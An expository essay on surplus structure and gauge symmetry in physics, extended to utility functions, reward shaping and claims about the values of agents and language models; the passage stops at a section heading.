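# Surplus structure in mathematical models of agency and goals

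## What does it mean for a model of an agent to contain surplus structure?

In the philosophy of physics, surplus structure (also called "excess" or "superfluous" structure) is mathematical structure that differs between models representing the same situation. The phrase goes back to a 1975 paper by Michael Redhead. *Michael Redhead*, a memoir by Brown and Butterfield (2023), explains the idea as describing a system with more variables than one strictly needs. Redhead was thinking of theories such as electromagnetism, but the problem can arise wherever people put numbers on something. Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers put numbers on agents, meaning anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. The numbers represent how much the agent wants each outcome and how likely it thinks each outcome is. Only some of the arithmetic that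 these numbers allow corresponds to something in the agent.

### Models and their interpretation

A model is a mathematical object that someone uses to represent something else. The user has to supply an intended interpretation, because the mathematics alone does not determine what it represents. This interpretation pairs some parts of the mathematics with parts of the world and leaves others unpaired.

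Suppose a thermometer reads 10 degrees Celsius at dawn and 20 at noon. The noon reading is twice the dawn reading, but in Fahrenheit the same readings are 50 and 68, a ratio of about 1.36. The ratio of 2 is a representational artifact, a feature of the model that corresponds to nothing in the thing modelled, so it doesn't show that noon was twice as hot. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. A rise from 20 to 40 Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees, so the first is still twice the second. The freedom to use either scale is an example of representational redundancy, the freedom to represent one situation in several equally good ways.

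Ratios of temperature are meaningful on the Kelvin scale, whose zero is the lowest possible temperature. On that scale, noon was about 1.04 times as hot as dawn, and an ideal gas kept at constant pressure expands by the same factor. Ratios are meaningful when a quantity has a natural zero. Physicists had to discover that temperature has one, because Celsius readings alone don't show it.

Newton's physics is a more contested case. Newton held that every body has an absolute velocity, a speed and direction through space itself. Suppose two trains are moving along parallel tracks, one at 20 metres per second and the other at 30, and 100 metres per second is added to the velocities of both trains, the tracks, the Earth and the stars. The faster train still gains 10 metres on the slower one every second, and pendulums swing and planets orbit as before. In *Symmetry as a guide to superfluous theoretical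 structure*, Ismael and van Fraassen point out that distances and relative velocities are what people measure; a velocity in some frame of reference comes from a measurement plus a convention. Many philosophers conclude that absolute velocity is not real, although that conclusion needs a further argument.

### Symmetry, voltage and gauge

Adding the same velocity to everything is an example of a symmetry, a transformation of a theory's models that preserves the theory's laws or other specified features. For example, a snowflake looks the same after a turn of sixty degrees but not after a turn of fifty. Berghofer, François and colleagues (2021), in *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches*, define a symmetry by the features it leaves unchanged, and Gomes (2022), in *Why gauge?*, likewise treats it as the preservation of selected quantities. Features that a symmetry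 preserves are invariant under it, and features that it changes are variant. Under the uniform change of velocity, the gap of 10 metres per second between the trains is invariant and the speed of each train is variant.

Electric potential is a clear example of surplus structure. The potential at a point is the potential energy per unit of charge that a charged particle would have there, and a voltage is the difference in potential between two points. An engineer may assign the terminals of a nine-volt battery the potentials 0 and 9, or 1,000 and 1,009. A lamp connected to the terminals is equally bright either way, because the current depends only on the difference.

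The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) recounts how the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used an experiment of Michael Faraday's to show that a uniform shift in electric potential can be undetectable. When the outer surface of a hollow metal vessel is charged, the potential of everything inside rises equally, with no physical effect on the contents. Raising the temperature of everything inside, by contrast, would burn it. Maxwell added a qualification, which people often leave out, that if a wire runs from the ground through a hole in the vessel, charging the vessel changes the potential difference between the objects and the wire. So whether a uniform shift is detectable depends on the evidence base, the set of observations that one allows to count.

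A gauge transformation is a change in the mathematical description that people take to change nothing in the world. Physicists now mostly keep the term for theories in which the change can vary from place to place, but Redhead also used it in this older, wider sense, which is the one that carries over to agents. Since a whole family of equivalent descriptions is awkward to work with, people often pick one standard member, as an electrician does by setting the potential of the ground to zero. Physicists call this gauge fixing, and computer scientists call it canonicalization.

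### Redhead's definition

Redhead defined surplus structure precisely in a chapter of Brading and Castellani's *Symmetries in Physics* (2003). Let P be a physical structure, consisting of physical entities and the relations between them, and let M′ be a mathematical structure that a theorist uses to represent P. In the simplest case P and M′ are isomorphic, which means that their elements correspond one to one and all the relations carry over. Often, however, P is isomorphic to only a part M of M′. The surplus structure is then the rest of M′, along with the relations that its elements have to each other and to the elements of M. Redhead's simplest illustration is that electrical engineers use complex numbers for convenience when they calculate alternating currents. Real numbers are enough to represent the currents, so the other complex numbers are surplus.

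He also discusses the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 according to which can scratch which. The numbers from 2 to 11, or from 21 to 30, would work equally well. If we read the numbers only as ranks, the scale has redundancy but no surplus structure. But someone who divides 10 by 1 and concludes that diamond is ten times as hard as talc is using ratios, which correspond to nothing in the scratch tests.

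Surplus structure can acquire a physical meaning, and Redhead gives energy as an example. Nineteenth-century physicists first treated the sum of kinetic and potential energy as an auxiliary quantity that came from solving Newton's equations. They came to regard energy as physically real once they had the general law of conservation of energy. Berghofer and colleagues also warn that the boundary of surplus structure is hard to draw and may shift with new knowledge. Bradley and Weatherall (2019), in *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument*, argue that philosophers use the term "surplus structure" in two importantly different senses.

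### An agent and two rooms

An agent stands in a corridor with two doors, one to a library and one to a kitchen. When it knows which door is which, it always chooses the library.

The most basic description of this agent is that it prefers the library to the kitchen. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred outcome gets the higher number, say U(library) = 2 and U(kitchen) = 1. Such a function exists for any finite set of outcomes if the preferences are complete (for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z). The numbers 12 and 11, or 1,000 and −3, would represent the same preference equally well. In Redhead's terms, P consists of two rooms and one relation between them, while M′ is the whole number line with its zero, subtraction and division. The preference corresponds to one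 number being larger than the other, but nothing described so far corresponds to their ratio.

Now suppose the agent is unsure which door is which. Decision theorists usually represent its belief as a probability, for example 0.7 that the library is on the left. The expected utility of the left door is then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, and the right door's is 1.3, so an agent that maximizes expected utility goes left. If we double both utilities and add ten, the expected utilities become 13.4 and 12.6, and the agent still goes left. A positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by the same positive constant and then adds another constant to each, never changes which gamble has the highest expected utility.

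For choices that unfold over time, AI researchers generally use a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the standard definition, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The corridor and the two rooms can be the states, and the two doors the actions. The reward function assigns a number to each step, perhaps 2 for entering the library and 1 for entering the kitchen. A reward that arrives t steps later counts for γᵗ times as much, so with γ = 0.9, entering the library one step later counts for 1.8. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the modeller treats the agent as following a policy that maximises the expected discounted total reward.

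Reward functions also contain redundancy. Doubling every reward leaves the best policies unchanged. A less obvious family of changes, called potential shaping, also preserves them. It assigns a number (a "potential") to each state, then adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Jenner and colleagues explicitly compare potential shaping to the gauge transformations of classical mechanics.

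### Claims about how much a system values something

Suppose a safety researcher studies the agent in the corridor and reports that it values the library twice as much as the kitchen. If the only evidence is that the agent keeps choosing the library, "twice" comes from the researcher's choice to assign the values 2 and 1. Values of 12 and 11 would fit the same behavior, but the researcher would then have reported that the agent values the library nine percent more. This matters because people build on such statements.

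In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, asked which they preferred, and fitted utilities to the answers. They concluded that value systems had emerged in the models, that some of the values were alarming, and that developers should learn to control them directly. Their best-known finding is an "exchange rate" at which OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

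Whether the objection about ratios applies to such a finding depends on how the researchers computed it. They treated each utility as noisy, with an average μ and a spread σ, so that the probability of choosing x over y depends on μ(x) − μ(y) divided by the combined spread √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²). If the library and the kitchen have averages of 2 and 1, each with a spread of 0.5, the formula predicts that the agent picks the library about 92 percent of the time. Averages of 12 and 11 with the same spreads also give 92 percent, as do averages of 4 and 2 with spreads of 1. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits the same kind of model and also says that the probability of a choice rises with the difference between two utilities. Because the probability depends on that difference, the zero point is arbitrary, as it was for the battery.

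The ten-for-one exchange rate does not depend on the zero or unit of the utility scale. Mazeika and colleagues found it by fitting a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then looking for numbers of lives with equal utility. Equal utilities stay equal when the whole scale is shifted or rescaled. The figure may still be wrong for other reasons.

They measured how similar two models' values are using cosine similarity, which treats each list of utilities as an arrow and measures the angle between the arrows. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Suppose one agent assigns utilities of 2 and 1 to the library and the kitchen, and another assigns 1 and 2. They rank the rooms in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.8. Adding ten to every utility raises it to 0.996, while shifting each agent's utilities so that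 they average zero lowers it to −1. Cosine similarity between utilities is therefore meaningful only once the analyst has fixed the zero by a sensible rule.

### Idealization and error

An idealization is a deliberate, false simplification, like the frictionless slope of school physics, and it differs from surplus structure. Redhead notes that his P is usually already a simplified version of the world, so idealization enters in the step from the world to P, and surplus structure in the step from P to the mathematics. Adding friction to the model of the slope changes its predictions and normally improves them, whereas moving the zero of potential changes no prediction about the battery. Assuming that the agent in the corridor has the same preference at midnight as at noon is an idealization, and a more detailed model could include the time of day.

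Error is different again, because the model gets wrong something that its user meant it to get right. The agent may in fact prefer the kitchen. Or it may pick the library when the question takes one form and the kitchen when it takes another, in which case no single pair of numbers fits its answers, and neither shifting nor rescaling will help. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested for this second kind of error. The study gave language models a person's stated preferences, asked them in several ways about flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms, and checked whether one utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce the average answers. It concludes that the judgments are not self-consistent. Even if they had been, they could still have misdescribed the person.

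This worry applies to the exchange rates between lives. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a language model ranks countries differently depending on its deployment context. The study then refitted utilities for 50 outcomes separately in each context to test whether the exchange rates also shift. If they do, a single ten-for-one figure is at best an idealization that averages over contexts, and it is an error to use it to predict the model's choices in a context where the rate is different.

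## When does a symmetry show that a feature is not real?

Philosophers call a uniform change in the velocity of everything, as in the example of the two trains, a boost. Boosts are symmetries of Newton's laws, and Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, examines the step from that fact to the conclusion that absolute velocity is not real. He calls it the symmetry-to-reality inference. In outline:

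1. A certain set of laws is the complete set of laws of motion for our world.
2. Some feature varies under the symmetries of those laws.
3. Therefore that feature is not real.

Physicists often infer from a symmetry that a feature is not real. Whether two distant events happen at the same time varies under the symmetries of special relativity, so physicists conclude there is no absolute simultaneity. If multiplying every mass by the same factor turned out to be a symmetry of Newton's laws, the same reasoning would imply that only the relationships between masses are real.

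However, the conclusion doesn't follow by logic alone. A person can believe that Newton's laws are true and complete, agree that absolute velocity varies under their symmetries, and still believe that absolute velocity is real without contradicting herself. Dasgupta asks what mistake she would be making.

### Redundancy and objectivity

A common answer is that absolute velocity is redundant. Dasgupta considers several meanings of "redundant" and finds none that justifies the inference. The word might mean that the feature makes no difference to what happens later. But absolute velocity, if it exists, does make a difference. A spacecraft coasting through absolute space at 20 metres per second at noon will still be moving at 20 at one o'clock, and it would be moving at 120 if it had been moving at 120 at noon, so the earlier velocity helps to explain the later one.

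Calling a feature redundant might also mean that the laws can be stated without mentioning it. This is true of absolute velocity, because physicists can state Newton's laws in Galilean spacetime, which has a standard for whether a body is accelerating but none for how fast it is moving. But laws describe how things behave, and a theory's account of what exists is a separate part of it. Dasgupta sees no obvious reason why everything in that account must appear in the laws. Redundancy could also mean that models differing only in the feature represent the same situation, but nobody could know this about boosted models without already knowing that absolute velocity is not real.

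Another tradition, which includes the mathematician Hermann Weyl and the philosopher Robert Nozick, ties invariance to objectivity. On this view, an objective fact looks the same from every perspective. Velocity fails this test because a passenger and a person on the platform assign the train different speeds. Acceleration also fails, because a driver who is speeding up can describe herself as at rest and the road as accelerating backwards. But acceleration is arguably real in Newton's physics, since it has effects such as the curved surface of the water in a spinning bucket, so a feature can depend on perspective and still be real.

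### From variant to undetectable

Dasgupta repairs the argument by adding a step. He first infers from the premises about laws and symmetries that the feature is undetectable. He then appeals to a version of Occam's razor, the norm that other things being equal we should prefer theories without undetectable structure. A feature is undetectable in this sense if no physically possible process could make it affect our senses, even indirectly. Electrons are detectable because a particle accelerator can turn their presence into an image on a screen.

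To see why absolute velocity is undetectable, suppose an engineer builds a device that is meant to display "at rest" if a body is at rest in absolute space and "moving" if it is not. She puts a body at rest in front of it, and the screen displays "at rest". Consider a world exactly like hers, except that everything in it moves five miles per hour faster towards the north. The body in that world is moving, but the screen still displays "at rest", because the added velocity changes no relative positions and so the marks on the screen form the same words. Newton's laws hold in that world too, so this is how the device behaves according to those laws. The device therefore doesn't detect absolute velocity, and the same argument applies to any other design.

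Read and Møller-Nielsen point out in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries* that the argument relies on more than Newton's laws of motion. It also assumes that masses, forces and people's states of mind do not depend on absolute velocity. A person with an absolute speedometer in the corner of her visual field would know how fast she was going, even though a boost would never change what she wrote down. Nobody believes that people have such a speedometer, but the reason comes from general scientific knowledge about people.

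The clause "other things being equal" also matters. Newton believed in absolute velocity even though he knew it was undetectable. His bucket experiment led him to think that motion relative to other bodies could not explain everything about motion, and he knew of no theory with absolute acceleration but without absolute velocity. Dasgupta considers his belief rational, because the norm gives a reason to drop a feature only when a good enough theory without it is available.

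A puzzle from the philosopher David Baker led Dasgupta to restrict the norm further. In it, two kinds of particle, Aons and Bons, behave identically except under rare conditions. Turning every untested Aon (one that never meets those conditions) into a Bon, and every untested Bon into an Aon, changes nothing observable. Yet it would be odd to conclude that untested Aons and Bons do not differ, since tested ones do. Dasgupta answers that the norm applies only to undetectable features that are not defined in terms of detectable ones. "Being an untested Aon" is undetectable only because of the word "untested".

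### Which transformations count?

The symmetry used so far was an easy example, but a general definition is much harder to find. The obvious candidate is that a symmetry is any transformation that turns solutions of the theory's equations into solutions, where a solution is a history that the laws allow. *Symmetry and Equivalence* (Belot, 2013) examines the combination of this definition with the principle that solutions are physically equivalent if and only if a symmetry relates them. Together they imply that all solutions are equivalent, so the theory describes only one possible situation. Suppose one solution has a single particle at rest and another has ten particles in motion. Swapping the two and leaving all other solutions alone turns solutions into solutions, so the swap is a symmetry and the two solutions are physically equivalent. The same argument applies to any pair of solutions.

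Stricter mathematical definitions also have problems. Baker (2022), in *What Are Symmetries?*, recounts two of Belot's examples. If a symmetry has to preserve the Lagrangian (kinetic energy minus potential energy), then symmetries relate all the motions of a weight on a spring, even gentle and violent ones. If it has to preserve the total energy, then boosts don't count, because they change kinetic energy, and the inference loses its best example. Belot challenged his readers to find a general formal definition on which symmetry-related solutions are always physically equivalent.

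Ismael and van Fraassen had already suggested an answer that involves observation. They note that whether structure is superfluous depends on what one wants it for. A part that a machine doesn't need for its job may still matter to an antiques collector. For a physical theory, they sort quantities by their connection to experience. Qualitative features are those that people can perceive directly, even by roughly telling apart colours, textures or smells. Measurable quantities, such as mass, affect what people perceive, perhaps through a long chain of instruments and calculations. Unmeasurable quantities have no effect on what people perceive, and superfluous structure is associated with these. A symmetry reveals such structure only if it preserves the laws and every qualitative feature of every model.

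A symmetry shows that a feature is not real only if no one could observe a difference between the solutions it swaps. For example, a theory might have two laws, that there are exactly three objects and that each is either a black triangle or an orange square. Swapping black triangles and orange squares throughout preserves both laws, but anyone could see the difference, so the swap does not show that any feature is superfluous. A theory that splits Newton's force into two parts, "morce" and "gorce", which affect bodies only through their sum, has a symmetry that meets the condition. Adding to one part and subtracting the same amount from the other changes nothing that anyone could observe.

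Ismael and van Fraassen count a difference as superfluous only if it would have no visible effect in any physically possible situation. An empty bucket spinning in an otherwise empty Newtonian universe looks the same as one standing still, but if the buckets held water, the water would climb the sides of only the spinning one. They therefore treat the two buckets as different.

Read and Møller-Nielsen object to the emphasis on direct perception. Many measurable quantities are not directly perceptible, so a transformation could change one of them without changing anything we directly perceive, and wrongly count as showing that the quantity is superfluous structure. They add that physics has changed people's minds about what they perceive. Before relativity, almost everyone would have said that they perceive the spatial distance between two events, but that distance depends on the frame of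 reference.

Dasgupta worries about the same history. If physicists learn which physical features they observe partly by reasoning from symmetries, they can't use a list of those features to decide what the symmetries are. He proposes an epistemic definition, one based on what people can know. A symmetry must preserve the laws and the way things look, or else preserve which everyday reports are correct. "The trolley travelled two metres" is such a report, and people can agree on it before they settle what space and time are like.

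This definition makes the step from "variant" to "undetectable" safe, but Read and Møller-Nielsen argue that it also makes the notion of symmetry redundant. If a transformation counts as a symmetry only once we know that nobody could observe its effects, the inference reduces to the advice not to believe in undetectable things. Physicists generally define symmetries mathematically and then have to discover, by a separate argument, that some of them relate situations nobody could tell apart. Read and Møller-Nielsen would keep several definitions of symmetry and make that argument case by case.

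The hard part of arguing from a symmetry that a feature is not real seems to be justifying the claim that nobody could detect the transformation. That justification has to come from outside the mathematics, and it can fail. Until 1956 physicists commonly assumed that no experiment could reveal an absolute difference between left and right, and then Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues found one in the radioactive decay of cobalt-60. Fletcher (2018), in *On Surplus Structure Arguments*, uses this case to argue that physicists revise their views of what is observable and what is symmetric together, each in light of the other. On his account, the argument from symmetry needs only laws that fit the evidence within some domain, not complete laws, but its results stay open to revision.

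### Permission or motivation

Philosophers disagree about whether we may treat two models as representing the same situation just because a symmetry relates them and nobody could observe the difference. *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation* (Møller-Nielsen, 2016) calls the view that we may do so straight away interpretational. Møller-Nielsen defends the motivational view, on which the symmetry only gives us a reason to look for a clear account of what the world is like that explains why the models are equivalent. On this view, the models represent different situations until someone finds such an account.

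Møller-Nielsen's main argument concerns explanation. A Newtonian who thinks of acceleration as a change in absolute velocity, and uses it to explain why the water climbs the bucket, can't just declare absolute velocity unreal. She also has to explain what acceleration is instead, and Galilean spacetime provides such an explanation. Møller-Nielsen admits that, on his view, anyone without one has to accept facts that nobody could ever detect. He thinks this drawback is worth accepting, because the Newtonian who accepts those facts at least understands why they can't be detected.

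Baker replies that no current theory describes the most fundamental level of reality, so it's no surprise if a theory leaves some equivalences unexplained. Physicists had good reason to deny absolute rest as soon as they had special relativity, before Hermann Minkowski worked out a geometry of spacetime that has no place for it. Baker does concede something to the other side. Confidence that two models are equivalent should not exceed confidence that an acceptable theory without the disputed feature exists, even if nobody has written it yet. This is a sensible rule, and it makes the disagreement largely one of degree. (Whether to rewrite a theory without the feature, or to keep the old mathematics and declare the variants equivalent, is a separate question.)

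### An idle quantity that leaves a trace

Electromagnetism shows how the premise about complete laws can fail. Besides the electric potential, physicists use a vector potential, which assigns an arrow to every point in space. They can calculate the magnetic field from it. Many vector potentials give the same magnetic field, and gauge transformations turn one into another. In classical physics, only the fields exert forces on charged particles, so the vector potential looks like a mere aid to calculation.

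When a current runs through a long, tightly wound coil, the magnetic field is ideally confined to the inside of the coil, but the vector potential outside is not zero everywhere. If a beam of electrons is split so that one half passes on each side of the coil and the halves meet on a screen, the electrons form a pattern of stripes because they behave as waves. Changing the current shifts the stripes, although the electrons travel only where there is no magnetic field. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm predicted this in 1959, and experiments have confirmed it.

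The shift depends on the difference between what the potential contributes along the two paths. Suppose the contributions are 5 on the left and 2 on the right. A gauge transformation might turn them into 9 and 6. The paths start and finish at the same places, so the transformation must add the same amount to each, and the difference remains 3. This difference can also be found by adding up the potential around a closed loop that encircles the coil. Afriat (2013) notes in *Is the world made of loops?* that everyone agrees the loop total is the same for all potentials connected by gauge transformations. So no experiment reveals the value of the potential at a point, but a quantity built from those values does affect where the stripes appear.

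What is real in this situation remains controversial. Mulder (2021), in *Gauge-underdetermination and shades of locality in the Aharonov-Bohm effect*, examines the view that the potential itself is physically real, which faces the problem that different potentials fit the same evidence. Another view is that only the loop totals are real, but it is hard to see how a loop spread out around the coil acts on an electron at one place. Afriat finds no good reason to prefer the loops, arguing that picking one of the many loops around the coil is no less arbitrary than picking one potential out of its class. Ismael and van Fraassen observe that the potentials have all the formal signs of superfluous structure, yet removing them seems to leave no local explanation of the effect. *The Aharonov-Bohm effect* (2025) argues that a different mathematical object, the covariant derivative, allows a local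 explanation without potentials.

Whoever is right, a physicist in 1900 who took the classical laws to be complete would have concluded that nothing about the potential outside the coil could affect an electron there. The gauge symmetry still holds today. The physicist's mistake would have been to assume that the known ways of detecting a difference were the only ones.

### The same inference about agents

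These philosophers were writing about physics, but one can make a parallel argument about an agent:

1. The agent's observed choices are the complete evidence about it.
2. Some feature of a model of the agent can vary without changing how well the model fits those choices.
3. Therefore the feature is undetectable.
4. Therefore, other things being equal, the feature is not real.

The problem is with the first premise. Dasgupta's argument about the measuring device worked because a boost changes the velocity of everything, including the device, its screen and the person reading it. If Newton's laws are complete, they cover all of these, so nothing is left that could detect the boost. A decision model covers far less. A model of the agent in the corridor contains only two doors, two rooms, utilities and probabilities. If the agent is a robot, the model leaves out its memory, program and training.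 A change that doesn't affect the choices in the model may still correspond to a difference in the robot that an engineer could find by examining it.

Suppose two robots always choose the library. One has a program that steers it towards books, while the other's program steers it towards warmth, and the library has the only radiator in the building. A modeller who sees only their choices can describe either robot as seeking books or as seeking warmth. But the robots differ, and the modeller could discover this by reading the programs or by moving the radiator to the kitchen.

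The observed choices don't identify the robots' goals, because models with different goals fit those choices equally well. The difference between the goals may still be real, in the sense that something in the robots corresponds to it. Whether a feature is identified depends on the evidence and can change when someone collects more. Moving the radiator reveals a difference between the robots that already existed while their choices agreed.

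An evidence base that is too small leads to a version of Belot's problem. Suppose the building also has a garden that nobody has ever offered to the agent. Three strict rankings put the library above the kitchen, with the garden at the top, in the middle or at the bottom, and all three fit the agent's record perfectly. The inference then implies that there is no fact about where the agent ranks the garden. With no observed choices, every ranking would fit and the agent would have no preferences. The inference therefore implies that the less anyone has observed of an agent, the fewer preferences it has, which can't be right.

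A defender of the inference could reply that the first premise should cover all the choices the agent would make in any possible situation. This follows Ismael and van Fraassen's treatment of the empty bucket, and it handles both the garden and the radiator. Someone who thinks that preferences are only dispositions to choose could even accept the revised premise as true by definition. But nobody observes all those choices, so the revised premise doesn't justify dismissing a feature because it makes no difference to the recorded choices. The premise is also still about preferences, not the whole machine. Two programs could make identical choices in every situation, one by calculating expected utilities and the other by looking up the answer in an enormous table. That difference is superfluous to someone who only wants to predict the choices, but it matters to an engineer who is about to modify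 the program.

Fletcher's weaker premise, that a theory need only fit the evidence within a domain, supports a more modest conclusion. If a utility model fits an agent's choices between the library and the kitchen, then whatever can vary without affecting that fit is surplus for predicting those choices. This result is useful as long as nobody extends it to choices outside that domain, such as whether to go to the garden. Physicists needed a difficult experiment to learn that nature distinguishes left from right, but giving the agent one more option could be enough to show that a supposedly surplus feature matters.

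A difference inside the machine also need not be a difference in what the agent values. Suppose the engineer opens the first robot and finds the numbers 2 and 1 stored next to "library" and "kitchen". The stored numbers are real, and one is twice the other. But if the program only checks which number is larger, replacing them with 12 and 11 would change nothing else about the robot, so it would be wrong to report that it values the library twice as much. If the program also multiplies each number by a fixed amount of battery charge to set how much charge to use in reaching that room, then the ratio affects what the robot does. The engineer can't tell these cases apart from the stored numbers alone and has to find out how the rest of the program uses them.

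Some features of agent models can still reasonably be called unreal, such as the zero point of the utilities in the corridor. In the simple case where the program only compares the numbers, neither the choices nor the machinery depends on the zero, and a ranking of the rooms describes the agent well without it. Møller-Nielsen requires a common description of this kind before he will treat two models as equivalent. The two robots have none, beyond the fact that they have both gone to the library so far. His caution also matters more in practice for agents than for absolute velocity. Someone who wrongly treats two boosted Newtonian worlds as the same will never make a false prediction because of it, but someone who treats the two robots as the same will be wrong about one of them as soon as the radiator moves.

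## Should surplus structure be removed?

If a modeller decides that the zero and the unit of an agent's utilities correspond to nothing in the agent, she can handle the mathematics in several ways. She could rewrite the model using only features that don't depend on the zero or the unit, such as which gambles the agent prefers. Philosophers of physics call this reduction. She could keep the numbers but treat two utility functions as equivalent whenever a positive affine transformation turns one into the other, which the philosopher Neil Dewar named sophistication. She could fix a gauge, for example by giving the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1. Or she could leave the model as it is and not interpret the zero or the unit.

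### Reduction and its costs

*Sophistication about Symmetries* (Dewar 2019) compares reduction with sophistication using a toy theory about gloves. Every glove is left-handed or right-handed, and none is both. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout preserves the theory. If the labels are only a convention, then a model with one left glove and two right gloves represents the same situation as a model with two left gloves and one right. Reduction replaces both words with a single relation, "has the same handedness as", while sophistication keeps both words but counts the two models as isomorphic.

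Dewar first objects that reduction is difficult. The theorist has to find enough invariant features to capture everything the symmetry leaves unchanged, and then find laws for them that allow neither too many situations nor too few. In electromagnetism, the electric and magnetic fields are enough in ordinary space but not in a region with a hole in it, such as the space around the coil in the Aharonov-Bohm effect. The totals around loops are enough there, but Dewar says it is an open question whether anyone can write suitable equations for them.

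He also thinks reduction can lose explanations. Moving a charge around a closed loop in a static electric field takes no net work. The theory with potentials explains this: net work depends only on the difference between the starting and ending potentials, which are the same for a closed loop. A theory with only the electric field has to add this fact as a separate law. Likewise, the reduced theory of gloves needs an axiom that if one glove matches a second and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third. This follows from the definition if "matches" means that both gloves are left-handed or both are right-handed.

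Preferences seem to fit this pattern. If an agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, its preferences must be transitive, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. A theory stated only in terms of preferences has to assume transitivity. Utilities do explain why a robot that calculates expected utilities has transitive preferences, but if a robot looks up its choices in a table, a utility function only summarises the table. Dewar's argument from explanation therefore supports keeping utilities only when the agent contains something like them.

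### Sophistication and its critics

Sophistication has an external and an internal version. In the external version, the theorist keeps the old models and declares that the symmetry transformations are isomorphisms. In the internal version, she builds new models from objects that lack the unwanted structure. For the electric potential, Dewar replaces the number line with a line that has distances and a direction but no marked zero. On that line it makes sense to ask how far apart two potentials are, but not whether one is twice the other.

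Dewar proves that the reduced and sophisticated theories are equivalent in the glove and electrostatic examples, in a mathematical sense explained below. He thinks they attribute the same structure to the world and differ only in what they explain. He doesn't object to leaving a theory alone and just saying that its symmetry-related models represent the same situation, but he warns that some mathematics is needed to show that this causes no trouble. He regards sophistication as a careful version of this attitude.

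*We Have Never Been Sophisticated* (Bradley and Weatherall, 2025) recounts an objection by Martens and Read that the external version stipulates which transformations preserve the structure without saying what that structure is. For utility this objection has a good answer, because the structure that positive affine transformations preserve is exactly the agent's preferences between gambles.

Bradley and Weatherall accept external sophistication but criticize the internal version, which they argue does not differ in any important way from reduction when the theory is about fields. The difference is clear in the glove example, where reduction replaces the axioms while sophistication keeps them and changes the kind of model they describe. But physicists don't usually state field theories as formal axioms. Whether they use reduction or internal sophistication, they design new mathematical objects,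 and isomorphisms between them, to remove unwanted distinctions.

Bradley and Weatherall also doubt that a symmetry is a defect in itself. The relation "has the same handedness as" has a symmetry too, because reversing the order of every pair of gloves makes no difference, and nobody wants to remove that symmetry. The original theory can also express something the reduced one can't. Anyone who agrees with Kant that a glove alone in the universe would still be either left or right has a reason to keep the words "left" and "right". Bradley and Weatherall conclude that the choice between formulations should depend on what people need the theory to express.

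Gomes (2026), in *Making Symmetry Explicit*, proposes that people can safely ignore a symmetry when it preserves everything their formulation holds fixed. Turning a globe moves the continents to different points of the sphere, but the sphere stays the same, so nobody worries that the geography has changed. Similarly, textbooks on general relativity rarely discuss the freedom to move the fields around on the underlying set of spacetime points. They do discuss it when they treat gravity as a small disturbance of a flat spacetime, because most of these transformations don't preserve the flat background. Gomes finds that this proposal fits a sample of standard textbooks well, but adds that people also have to deal with symmetry explicitly when they compare models or join descriptions of different regions.

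Much the same is true of utilities. A modeller who only wants to know which gamble has the highest expected utility can ignore where the zero is. But suppose an engineer adds a rule that a robot shuts down whenever the expected utility of its best option is below 0. Adding ten to every utility without changing the rule could prevent the robot from ever shutting down, so the engineer can no longer choose the zero arbitrarily.

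### Fixing a gauge

If an agent assigns utility 2 to the library and 1 to the kitchen, rescaling so that the best outcome is 1 and the worst is 0 turns these utilities into 1 and 0. Utilities of 12 and 11 also become 1 and 0. The two descriptions of the same preferences are now identical, which makes them easy to store and compare.

However, the standard description still has a zero and a unit, and a reader who doesn't know where they came from may think they represent something about the agent. They can also change for irrelevant reasons. If the modeller adds a cellar with a utility of −3 on the original scale, the kitchen's standardised utility rises from 0 to 0.8, although the agent likes the kitchen no more than before. Standardisation also fails for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, because it requires dividing by the difference between the best and the worst, which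 is zero.

### The compass example

Fixing a gauge in an important sense makes a model more complex, even though it seems to simplify it. The earlier paper by Bradley and Weatherall explains why with an example that uses vectors (arrows) to represent compass directions in Irvine, California.

At first the arrows have no angles between them and no common measure of length. One can only add them together and stretch, shrink or reverse them. Any nonzero arrow can represent North, because nothing distinguishes it from the others. East can then be any arrow that doesn't lie along the same line as North. These two choices determine the other compass directions. South is the reverse of North, and north-east lies along the sum of North and East.

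Now suppose the arrows come with lengths and angles. North can be any arrow of length 1, but East has to be at right angles to it, which leaves two possibilities for East. If two of the arrows are already labeled "North" and "East", there is no choice to make.

Adding structure reduces the freedom to choose because an isomorphism has to preserve all the structure, so fewer transformations qualify with each new feature. Scales of measurement work the same way. Fewer relabellings preserve what is meaningful in Celsius than in the Mohs hardness ranking, and fewer still preserve what is meaningful in Kelvin.

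The freedom to pick any arrow as North is representational redundancy. Someone who tries to remove it by labelling the arrows has to add structure. Surplus structure is different, and Bradley and Weatherall illustrate it with an example from James Ladyman, in which a modeller represents the colourless particles of a gas by billiard balls and then paints the balls. A model with red balls and a model with blue balls are not isomorphic, since they differ in colour, but they represent the same gas. The modeller removes this redundancy by taking away structure, in this case the paint.

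The advice to remove surplus structure can conflict with the advice to remove representational redundancy. Bradley and Weatherall endorse the first and reject the second, at least as a way of making theories more economical.

### A test for what a change of theory forgets

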